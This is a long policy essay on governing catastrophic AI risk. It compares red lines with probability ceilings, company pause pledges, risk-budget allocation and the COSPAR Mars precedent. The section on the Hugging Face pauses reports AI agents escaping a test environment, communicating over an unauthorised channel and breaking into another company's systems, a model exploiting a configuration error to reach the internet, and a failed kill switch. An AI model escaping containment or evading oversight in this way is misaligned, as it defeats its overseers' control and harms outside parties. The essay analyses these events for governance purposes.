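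The case against OpenAI's response is that it continued some development of Astra while it was still building the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the pause on 7 August covered only activities that fell short of the new security rules. A stricter company would have treated "cannot rule out" as a crossing and stopped everything until it had finished the standards. OpenAI also restarted the large run four days before it formally declared a crossing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had decided to rewrite the framework while still applying it.

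Outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra's safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI's announcement gives no pass mark. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in tests that try to trick the model, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, and that further safeguards act as a backup. Whether this is enough depends on how much risk is tolerable, and OpenAI's framework doesn't give a maximum probability. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

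OpenAI's response is best described as adaptation. The company made a real sacrifice by slowing down and added safeguards it might otherwise have postponed, but it didn't halt development. It also made every important decision itself. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. This makes the framework, like the Seoul commitments, a poor model for a limit between rival states.

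Other companies' promises are no firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects to lose more than that by delaying a model would save money by breaking its promise, though it might still keep it to protect its reputation. The study assessed only documents, and a company with a vague policy may still behave well in a crisis.

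### The Hugging Face pauses

OpenAI's broadest stops in 2026 followed incidents in which its systems did something they shouldn't have. In July, its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion, as quoted in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level, so the halt rule didn't apply.

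OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running in research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. The company then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused one type of training on models intended for release for two weeks. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

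On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*).

These incidents seem to have influenced OpenAI more than the capability threshold did, perhaps because an intrusion has a victim and nobody has to argue about whether it happened. But the effects are hard to separate, because the July pauses overlapped with the assessment of Astra, and OpenAI gives both as reasons for slowing down.

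The September incident also showed that a company may be willing to stop a system but unable to do so in time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a model's work within 35 seconds. If that system breaks down, it blocks the models until it is working again.

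OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its staff. After the most serious type of alert, on-call teams have 30 minutes to prove conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is closer to commitment in Schelling's sense than the promise to halt development, because stopping is the default. The rule covers only OpenAI's own work, though, and the company can change it at any time.

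### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A company that pauses alone bears the full burden of stopping, and the world is little safer if a rival soon builds an equally dangerous model. A pledge to stop in those circumstances may never have been very credible. Withdrawing it openly is better than keeping it and then breaking it in a crisis, but Anthropic's withdrawal also showed rivals and governments that the company could drop the commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

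Nine months later, the company slowed down anyway, postponing the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Anthropic's shares rose more than 8 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see a short pause as a disaster.

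The delay shows that a company can slow down without an incident or a binding rule. But a competitor couldn't have predicted it, and nobody can infer from it what Anthropic would do if its next model crossed a line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

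Amodei now wants the law to do some of what the pledge did. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his proposal would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. He also argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, a criticism that fairly applies to what Anthropic did in February.

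### When the breach is a new estimate

If a company crosses a red line by breaking into another company's computers, there is a date, a victim and usually a culprit. A probability ceiling might be breached when a panel raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 8,000 a year. A government that wants to respond then has to persuade voters to pay for the response on the basis of a revised expert estimate.

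The panel can also revise its estimate again. If the new estimate threatens an important industry, the industry's government can fund more research, question the assumptions and ask for a second opinion. Six months later, the estimate might be back under the limit, at 1 in 11,000. Sometimes this will be a genuine correction, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the panel simply gave in to pressure.

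Probability ceilings weaken the audience costs that might otherwise hold leaders to their threats. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 survey experiment that a president who backed down lost less support if he said new information had changed his mind. A leader facing a probability ceiling can nearly always say this. With a red line, she has to claim that the forbidden act didn't happen or didn't count, which is harder when the evidence is good.

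False alarms are another problem. Suppose the true risk is half the ceiling, and random error leaves about two-thirds of yearly reports within a factor of two of the truth. Each report then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly putting the risk above the ceiling. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false breach in ten years is about 82 percent. Governments would soon stop taking the reports seriously. Requiring two reports in a row above the ceiling would lower the chance to about 18 percent, but it would delay the response to a real breach by a year.

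The main advantage of a probability ceiling is that it lets the parties measure how bad a breach is. An estimate of 1 in 8,000 warrants a weaker response than an estimate of 1 in 80, so the parties can agree on a response that puts little burden on them for the first and a heavier one for the second. Less burdensome responses are more credible, because governments have less reason to avoid carrying them out.

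A red line doesn't show how serious a violation is. A company crosses it whether it shows a forbidden system to a few researchers or releases it to everybody. If the only penalty is a complete trade embargo, other governments will be tempted to pretend that small violations didn't happen. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would draw this kind of line by banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

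A red line can be an absolute prohibition even if the penalties for crossing it vary, as they do for most crimes. In 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a far milder penalty than airstrikes. A red line doesn't include a scale of penalties, so the drafters have to write one separately.

### A ladder of responses

The parties could agree on a ladder of responses before anybody crosses the limit. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, it might look like this:

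| Estimated yearly risk | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | A second panel reports within 60 days, and nobody releases a more capable system in the meantime |
| Above 1 in 3,000 | Developers stop their largest training runs |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Governments shut down the systems that add most to the risk |

When a red line is crossed, the next steps could depend on how many people had access to the forbidden system, whether the developer reported it, and whether anyone can still withdraw it.

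Each step needs a test that the parties accept in advance. OpenAI has called for international standards that create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Agreeing on such definitions is hard, as OpenAI's own proposals show. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One of his proposed measures is *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. But developers use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

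The ladder of responses also needs deadlines, since a developer that can delay a finding for a year may finish its system first. Governments should rehearse the responses, as the failed kill switch suggests. A country that shuts down the forbidden system and lets inspectors confirm it should also know when the restrictions will end, or it will have little reason to cooperate.

The most contentious question is who can trigger the escalating responses. A company has the best information but also the strongest reason to wait. Amodei would have state agencies or licensed third parties carry out the tests. Governments can overrule companies, but they may also protect their own industries. If the treaty requires consensus, the violator can block the response. Politics can also interfere when independent investigators decide whether a limit was crossed. In 2017, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal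 of the body that had investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any participant report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An American attempt in 2020 failed because most Council members thought the United States had lost the right to use the mechanism when it left the deal.

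An AI treaty could work the same way. An independent body, or perhaps any single party, would report a crossing, and the first step would follow automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this puts the burden on those who want to carry on. A country could also falsely report a crossing to slow down a rival, so the first step should be minor and reversible, such as an inspection. Stronger steps could require the independent body to confirm the crossing.

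Even a well-designed ladder of responses depends on governments being willing to use it against the violator. The sanctions on Iran hurt Iran far more than they hurt the countries that imposed them. If the violator were the United States or China, cutting off its trade would be extremely expensive for everyone else, so the threat might not be credible. An inspection, a public finding or a temporary stop to a single training run costs much less. Against a great power, the lower steps may therefore be more credible than the higher ones, even though the higher ones are meant for the most dangerous breaches.

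## Sharing out a global risk budget

The parties can't use a ladder of responses until they know whom to use it against. If five companies in three countries together push the yearly risk above a worldwide ceiling, each can say that the other four should cut back. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that AI companies already acknowledge that safety depends on what the others do. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The parties therefore have to treat the ceiling as a *risk budget* and give each country or developer a share of it as its own limit.

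### Adding up the shares

If developer *i* has a yearly probability *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe, and the developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where the product is the chance that no developer causes one. When the probabilities are small, the result is very close to their sum. Under a combined ceiling of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) a year, five developers with equal shares can therefore have 2 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 50,000) each, which gives an exact total of 0.000099996.

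A sixth developer with the same share would raise the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. To stay within the budget, every developer's share would have to shrink to 1 in 60,000, so the first five must become safer because a competitor has arrived. If the newcomer runs twice as many systems as each of the others, the parties also have to decide whether to divide the budget by developer or by system. With equal shares per developer, each of the newcomer's systems may carry only half as much risk as a competitor's. With equal shares per system, the first five developers get 1 in 70,000 each and the newcomer gets 1 in 35,000.

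Even a count of systems is a crude measure, because a system's danger depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply a system's expected harm by a factor that is 1 if the public can use the system through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights.

Failures may also coincide. Suppose the five original developers rely on the same safety software, and either a flaw in it makes all five fail or none of them fails. The total risk is then only 2 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that at least one developer fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, because the sum counts a joint failure once for each developer involved. Keeping the sum below 10⁻⁴ therefore keeps the total risk below 10⁻⁴, whether or not failures coincide.

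*Safety Cases* (2024) gives another reason the formula for independent failures can overstate the risk. If developers catch one AI system trying to copy its weights to an outside computer, they will probably watch similar systems more closely, so later attempts are less likely to succeed.

But the sum is an upper bound only if each developer's estimate includes the risk from the shared flaw, and assessors who miss the flaw in one estimate will probably miss it in all five. The sum also omits dangers that no single developer creates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which classifies how insurers' losses from AI could pile up, has a separate category for harm that arises when agents from different companies, such as two banks, interact. The parties could reserve a fifth of the budget for such dangers, which would leave each of the five developers 1 in 62,500.

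### Six rules of division

Imagine a world with only three countries. The table shows how much of the budget each would get under three simple rules:

| Rule | Country A (300 million people, 80% of AI activity) | Country B (1.4 billion people, 20% of AI activity) | Country C (300 million people, no AI activity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| By population | 15% | 70% | 15% |
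| By existing activity | 80% | 20% | 0% |

**Equal shares per state** favour small countries. If the 193 members of the United Nations split a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, each would get about 1 in 1.9 million. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would get the same share as India. Most advanced developers would need more than one country's share, so they would buy shares from governments that don't need them. People in countries without AI companies might benefit from these sales, but in large countries each person would get very little.

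**Division by population** comes closest to treating everyone who bears the risk equally, at least for extinction, which would kill everyone. It favours populous countries with small AI industries, which could sell their shares or leave them unused to slow AI development. The parties could use population figures from a fixed base year to avoid rewarding population growth. But governments would hold the shares, so a citizen who objects to the risk couldn't stop her government from selling.

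**Division by existing activity** favours today's leading developers and gives nothing to people in countries that bear the risk but have no AI industry. It also rewards whoever took the most risk before the limit existed, so companies that expect a treaty would have a reason to expand quickly before it takes effect. Its main attraction is political, since the countries that could block a treaty get the largest shares.

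**Division by benefit** would give a larger share of the risk budget to a developer whose systems find medicines than to one whose systems write advertisements. This rewards useful work without raising the ceiling on total risk. But someone has to measure the benefits, and every developer has a reason to exaggerate its own. People without a share do well only if the rule counts benefits that reach them.

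**An auction** favours companies that can earn the most from each unit of risk. It also rewards safety, because a company that halves its risk needs to buy only half as much of the budget. People without a share could receive the proceeds. Suppose the right to impose a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction for a year sells for $100 million. The full budget of 1 in 10,000 would then raise $10 billion, or $1.25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. Opponents of the treaty would surely notice that this price amounts to $12,500 per expected death.

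**No private share** means that no company may use any of the budget, which takes away the reward for getting ahead. Governments could do the dangerous work jointly or not at all. The nearest proposal for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues that stopping the race requires coordination among all relevant companies and governments. It reports that Elon Musk, who runs one of the competing companies, takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. People in countries without AI companies gain the most if the work stops, but if governments continue it jointly, these people are protected only if their own governments have a say.

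Dividing the budget by population is probably the fairest of the simple rules, but dividing it by existing activity is probably the easiest to get the most important countries to accept. A treaty could start with shares based on existing activity and move gradually towards shares based on population.

### The dispute over carbon

Climate negotiators have argued about similar rules for decades. A *carbon budget* is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of limiting warming to, say, 1.5°C. India has long favoured equal emission rights per person. Others want to count past emissions, which would leave little for the United States because it has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels so far.

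The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 mostly shared out emissions according to existing activity. It set targets for industrialised countries relative to their 1990 emissions and none for developing countries. Months before negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement without commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Russia's target was its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by more than a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it had a large surplus of permits to sell without making any further cuts.

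The European Union also began its carbon market by giving companies most of their permits for free, largely based on past emissions. Power companies raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits and kept the extra revenue. From 2013, most power companies had to buy their permits at auction.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on dividing the total and let each country choose its own target. The targets don't add up to what the temperature goals require. An AI treaty that let each country choose its own share of the risk would probably have the same problem.

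However, a limit on AI risk needs the agreement of far fewer countries, since most leading developers are in the United States and China. That might make a deal easier to reach, though the two could also agree on generous shares for themselves that leave everyone else worse off.

The analogy with carbon budgets fails when a country exceeds its share. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. Canada, which was far over its limit, instead announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. The extra emissions made the world slightly warmer, but other countries could still cut theirs to compensate.

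An AI developer allotted a 1 in 50,000 annual risk of catastrophe could take ten times that risk and still have a 99.98 percent chance of getting through the year without one. But the catastrophe could be extinction, so an AI treaty has to prevent developers from exceeding their shares rather than rely on them to make up for the excess afterward.

### A probability budget for Mars

Countries have divided a probability among themselves before. In the 1960s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars, where they could multiply and ruin the search for native life. According to NASA (2015), the agency began in 1959 with an absolute rule that staff must sterilise any payload that might hit another world. Killing every microbe proved nearly impossible without damaging the equipment, so the agency turned to probabilities.

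In 1964, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, adopted two probability limits. The chance that a lander carried even one living organism was to be less than 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit the planet was to be at most 3 in 100,000.

These were limits per mission, so the total risk could still grow with the number of missions. In 1966, a COSPAR subcommittee proposed a limit on the total instead, a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of biological exploration. COSPAR accepted this limit in 1969. Its decision, reproduced in *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017), assumed that the period would end in 1988 after 20 years and about 100 missions, so the limit averaged 1 in 100,000 per mission.

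COSPAR divided the total as follows:

| Country | Share of the total | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 2,300) |
| Soviet Union | 44% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 2,300) |
| All other countries together | 12% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 8,300) |

The split seems to have roughly followed existing activity. The two countries already sending spacecraft to other planets got 88 percent, and any country that wanted to start later had to share the rest.

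NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, according to their type and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. A contractor kept a running account of the risk from past and planned missions. The two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, each began with an allowance of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. The officer later raised the landers' combined allowance from 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded.

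Outsiders couldn't check whether the Soviet Union stayed within its share. Soviet scientists said they followed the guidelines, and had a policy of building three identical spacecraft and grinding up the parts of one to count its microbes. But the military ran the launches, and the scientists responsible for planetary protection had no authority over them. According to NASA's history, poorly sterilised Soviet spacecraft may already have contaminated Mars.

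### Why COSPAR dropped the number

By 1981, some of the people who worked with the budget wanted to abolish it. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) criticised its uncertain inputs, above all the chance that a microbe would grow on another planet. The method multiplied the number of microbes on a spacecraft by the chance that each would survive the journey, reach the planet and grow there. In the early 1960s, one NASA researcher had assumed that microbes would almost certainly grow on Mars. Scientists steadily lowered their estimates as they learned more about the planet, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government. A thousandfold cut in the estimated chance of growth made the calculated risk from every spacecraft a thousand times lower.

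Each mission's share also depended on how many missions would follow, which nobody knew. In practice, new projects negotiated special values and often asked for waivers. A decade of exploration had also found no sign of life on other planets, so there was less to protect.

In 1984, COSPAR removed the figure of 1 in 1,000 from its guidelines and sorted missions into five categories by destination and type. An orbiter around a body of no interest for the origin of life had no requirements, whereas a Mars lander needed clean-room assembly and a count of its microbes. Some numerical limits remained, but several became easier to check. Since 1994, Mars landers that don't look for life have had to be as clean as the Viking landers were before their final sterilisation. NASA implemented this as a limit of 300 bacterial spores per square metre and 300,000 in total, which a technician can check by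 sampling surfaces and counting the spores. COSPAR (2024) still uses the categories.

This precedent is encouraging for negotiations over AI, because a body that included scientists from both Cold War rivals put an exact number on a risk and divided it. But the stakes were much lower, because contamination would have harmed science rather than killed people. The problems that undermined the budget would probably be worse for AI. Assessors understand AI systems less well than biologists understood microbes, and nobody knows how many advanced systems companies will build by 2040. COSPAR was also able to relax its rules partly because the danger had come to seem smaller. If AI looks more dangerous over time, the parties will have to reduce shares of the risk budget that companies are already using.

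### Budgets over time

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", as quoted in *What is existential security*. The budget would cover existential risk, which he defines as the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. If this risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if it fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90 percent.

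A constant ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is almost exactly Ord's first case, so if the ceiling applied to extinction, it would have to keep falling to fit his budget. Ord's figures also cover every threat to humanity, so the total would have to be divided among AI and other threats, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Future generations would bear much of the risk but couldn't vote or bid for a share. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled part of a climate law unconstitutional, partly because the law would have let the country use up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 and left drastic cuts for later.

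The parties also need to decide whether developers may save unused risk. Suppose one of the five developers releases nothing for five years and then uses six years' allowance in the sixth. Its risk that year is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the yearly ceiling for the whole world. If all five do this, the total for the year is 6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,700. The risk over the six years is no higher than if each had used its share every year, so saving is compatible with a limit on cumulative risk but not with a yearly ceiling.

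If companies can't save unused shares of the risk budget for later years, they have a reason to release something before the year ends. Letting unused shares expire still seems wiser, because companies would probably use saved shares for their most advanced systems, whose risks are the hardest to estimate.

Risk a developer took without causing harm is different from risk it never took. Past successes seem to have been treated as a reason to increase Viking's risk allowance. This makes sense up to a point, because a spacecraft that has safely flown past Mars can no longer crash there. But if an agency could reclaim a 1 in 1,000 allowance after every success, it could take that risk 1,000 times, with a 63 percent chance of contaminating the planet at least once.

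The later rules for Mars orbiters have a similar weakness. Unless an orbiter is clean enough, it may have at most a 1 percent chance of crashing within 20 years of launch and a 5 percent chance within 50. These limits apply to each orbiter separately, so they don't limit the total risk from all of them. A hundred orbiters at the 20-year limit would produce an average of one crash within 20 years of launch.

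### Red lines and compliant developers

Parties to a red line don't have to divide a risk budget. If no one may release a system that can help make a pandemic pathogen, a newcomer follows the same rule as everyone else, and its arrival doesn't change anyone's obligations. This avoids most of the disputes over whether to allocate shares by population, past activity or auction.

But the total residual risk still grows with the number of developers. If each developer that follows the rule leaves a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe a year, five developers leave about 1 in 10,000 and fifty about 1 in 1,000. The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose have the same limitation. They would set a common minimum standard for every company, which makes companies easier to compare but doesn't cap the total risk as more companies meet it. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring accumulated risk across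 the industry as an open problem.

A red line therefore divides the residual risk without anyone deciding how. Whoever releases the most systems uses the largest share, as they would if the risk were divided by existing activity, except that newcomers can always add to the total. People in a country with no AI companies are exposed to all of this risk and get no permits to sell. A regulator could keep the total steady by demanding better tests as the number of developers grows. With fifty developers instead of five, each would have to be ten times safer, and the original five would probably object to meeting a stricter standard because forty-five others had joined.

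## Limits that combine prohibitions with a number

A regulator who demands better tests as developers multiply has to decide what total risk she is trying to hold steady, so she has already attached a number to her red line. A treaty could do this openly. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leave room for it, since they want red lines to hold every developer to "shared thresholds". There are three main ways to combine the two forms:

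- Prohibitions apply whatever anyone estimates, and a ceiling limits the risk that remains.
- Experts use a ceiling to decide where to put capability lines, and only the lines bind.
- Warning levels below a red line trigger scrutiny before a system reaches it.

### A ceiling on what the prohibitions leave

Under this design, an inspector first checks a new system against the list of prohibitions. If it violates any of them, the developer may not release it, and nobody estimates its risk. Otherwise, assessors estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe in some other way and compare their estimate with the ceiling. The ceiling covers dangers that nobody thought to list, and the prohibitions still apply if the assessors badly underestimate a risk.

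In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare safety rules across four industries and find that the US Food and Drug Administration already combines numerical limits, such as maximum pesticide residues, with rules on how manufacturers must work. A manufacturer with rats in its factory breaks those rules even if its food is within the residue limits.

The European Union's AI Act also has both parts, although neither would contribute much to a treaty on catastrophic risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, taking account of their severity and probability. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds that developers should define in advance which risks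 they would accept, and not proceed if a model's risk is unacceptable. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for companies that use a banned practice, and 3 percent for developers of general-purpose models that neglect their duties.

The EU has set no maximum probability of catastrophe, so each developer writes its own criteria. The EU's bans mostly protect people's rights, and none of them matches any of the five Beijing red lines. Some depend on likelihood. For instance, the ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

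British safety regulators use a more developed version of the ceiling, which divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is intolerable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and one in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

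Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the company has to add the safeguard unless it costs more than $500 million a year.

This middle region removes the incentive to stop improving once a system is barely under the ceiling. It also makes the exact position of the ceiling less important, because a company just below it still has to do a lot to reduce risk. However, it relies on the same risk estimates. If the assessors put the risk 100 times too low, the company can refuse any safeguard that costs more than $5 million. Critics also find the principle vague. Behrens and Özcan note that numerical thresholds play a smaller role in British nuclear regulation than in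 American or French regulation, and that the British regulator has to judge each plant individually. Rival states would probably not trust each other's regulators to make those judgments.

### Lines that experts set from a ceiling

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend using numerical limits mainly to decide where capability thresholds should be. Adapted to a treaty, their method would have four steps:

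1. The parties define a catastrophe and the highest probability of it that they will accept.
2. Experts build risk models of how AI systems could cause it.
3. The experts use the models to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the ceiling.
4. That level becomes the line, and inspectors check only whether a system is over it.

Suppose the ceiling is a 1 in 100,000 chance per system per year of a pandemic that kills a million people. Experts think that one group a year will try to make a pathogen with a given system's help. They estimate the group's chance of success from the system's score on a test of laboratory planning: 1 in 1 million for a score of 40, 1 in 100,000 for 60 and 1 in 10,000 for 80. The red line is therefore a score of 60. If the experts expected three groups a year, the red line would be about 50.

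If the developer's safeguards would stop nine groups in ten, a system that scores 80 is also within the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues would allow such a system, because their capability thresholds depend on safeguards. A strict red line would stay at 60. Negotiators who used the method would have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that depends on safeguards.

The advantage of this design is that inspectors never have to estimate a probability. Experts debate the number when they draft or review the red lines, not each time a company wants to release an AI system. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge which general requirements to impose on power plants.

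A common ceiling also makes different red lines comparable. Without one, drafters who consider hacking and biology separately might ban hacking systems that carry a 1 in 1 million risk while allowing biology systems that carry a 1 in 1,000 risk. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and not how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

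However, they want risk estimates to "inform" where a line goes, "but not determine" it, because they don't trust current estimates enough. Experts could keep a line that looks too lax under the risk models, for example because the capability is very beneficial or the estimates look unreliable. That much discretion may be sensible inside a company, but in a treaty, each government's experts would use it to dismiss inconvenient estimates as unreliable.

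Companies still have a reason to push the risk estimates down. A company whose next system will score 65 would like the experts to set the limit at 70. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate. But somebody still has to combine the assessors' estimates, and the stages probably aren't independent.

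### Warning levels below a red line

The participants in the Venice dialogue wanted early-warning thresholds somewhat short of each red line. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework that applies this idea by defining three zones. In the green zone, below a "yellow line", a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the yellow and red lines, it has to strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. Beyond the red line, it suspends development, deployment or both.

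When the laboratory tested leading models that month, none crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. If nearly every new model sets off a warning, regulators may start to treat warnings as a formality.

The consequences of a warning can be mild. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to run additional tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. Mild consequences make warnings easier to agree on and less tempting to evade, and a false alarm delays a company's product without banning it.

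The warning level, or yellow line, has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If the best systems gain 3 points a month on the laboratory-planning test and a thorough review takes six months, the yellow line must be at least 18 points below the red one. With a red line at 60, the yellow line could be no higher than 42. If the rate of progress doubled, the yellow line would have to fall to 24. Even then, a single large training run could take a developer's best system from below the yellow line to above the red one.

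For this reason, some proposals use the computing power for a training run as the warning, since a developer can work this out before the run starts. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The treaty sets a threshold for training computation, which government AI safety institutes can revise.
2. During the training of any model above it, the institutes test the model at intervals, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management.
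3. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the country that hosts the developer makes sure that work on it pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues don't define "unacceptable", and although they say the institutes may ask developers to prove that risks are below "quantified levels", they don't specify any levels. So two institutes could test the same model and agree on what it can do, but disagree about whether its development has to stop.

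Some proposals end in a ban. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. That ban starts at 2.5 times the level at which the EU only adds duties, 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their levels by risk instead. Above a "tolerable" level, only an international laboratory could develop AI, and above an "unacceptable" one, nobody could until adequate safety mechanisms became available. That condition effectively makes the top level a capability threshold.

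### What the surveyed experts wanted

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is the best evidence on what specialists think of such combinations. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 participants could respond to any of 98 statements, and 116 reached the end of the survey. A positive mean score indicates agreement, and the maximum is 2.

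| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| There should be several types of threshold with different roles | 1.13 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
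| Companies may understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |

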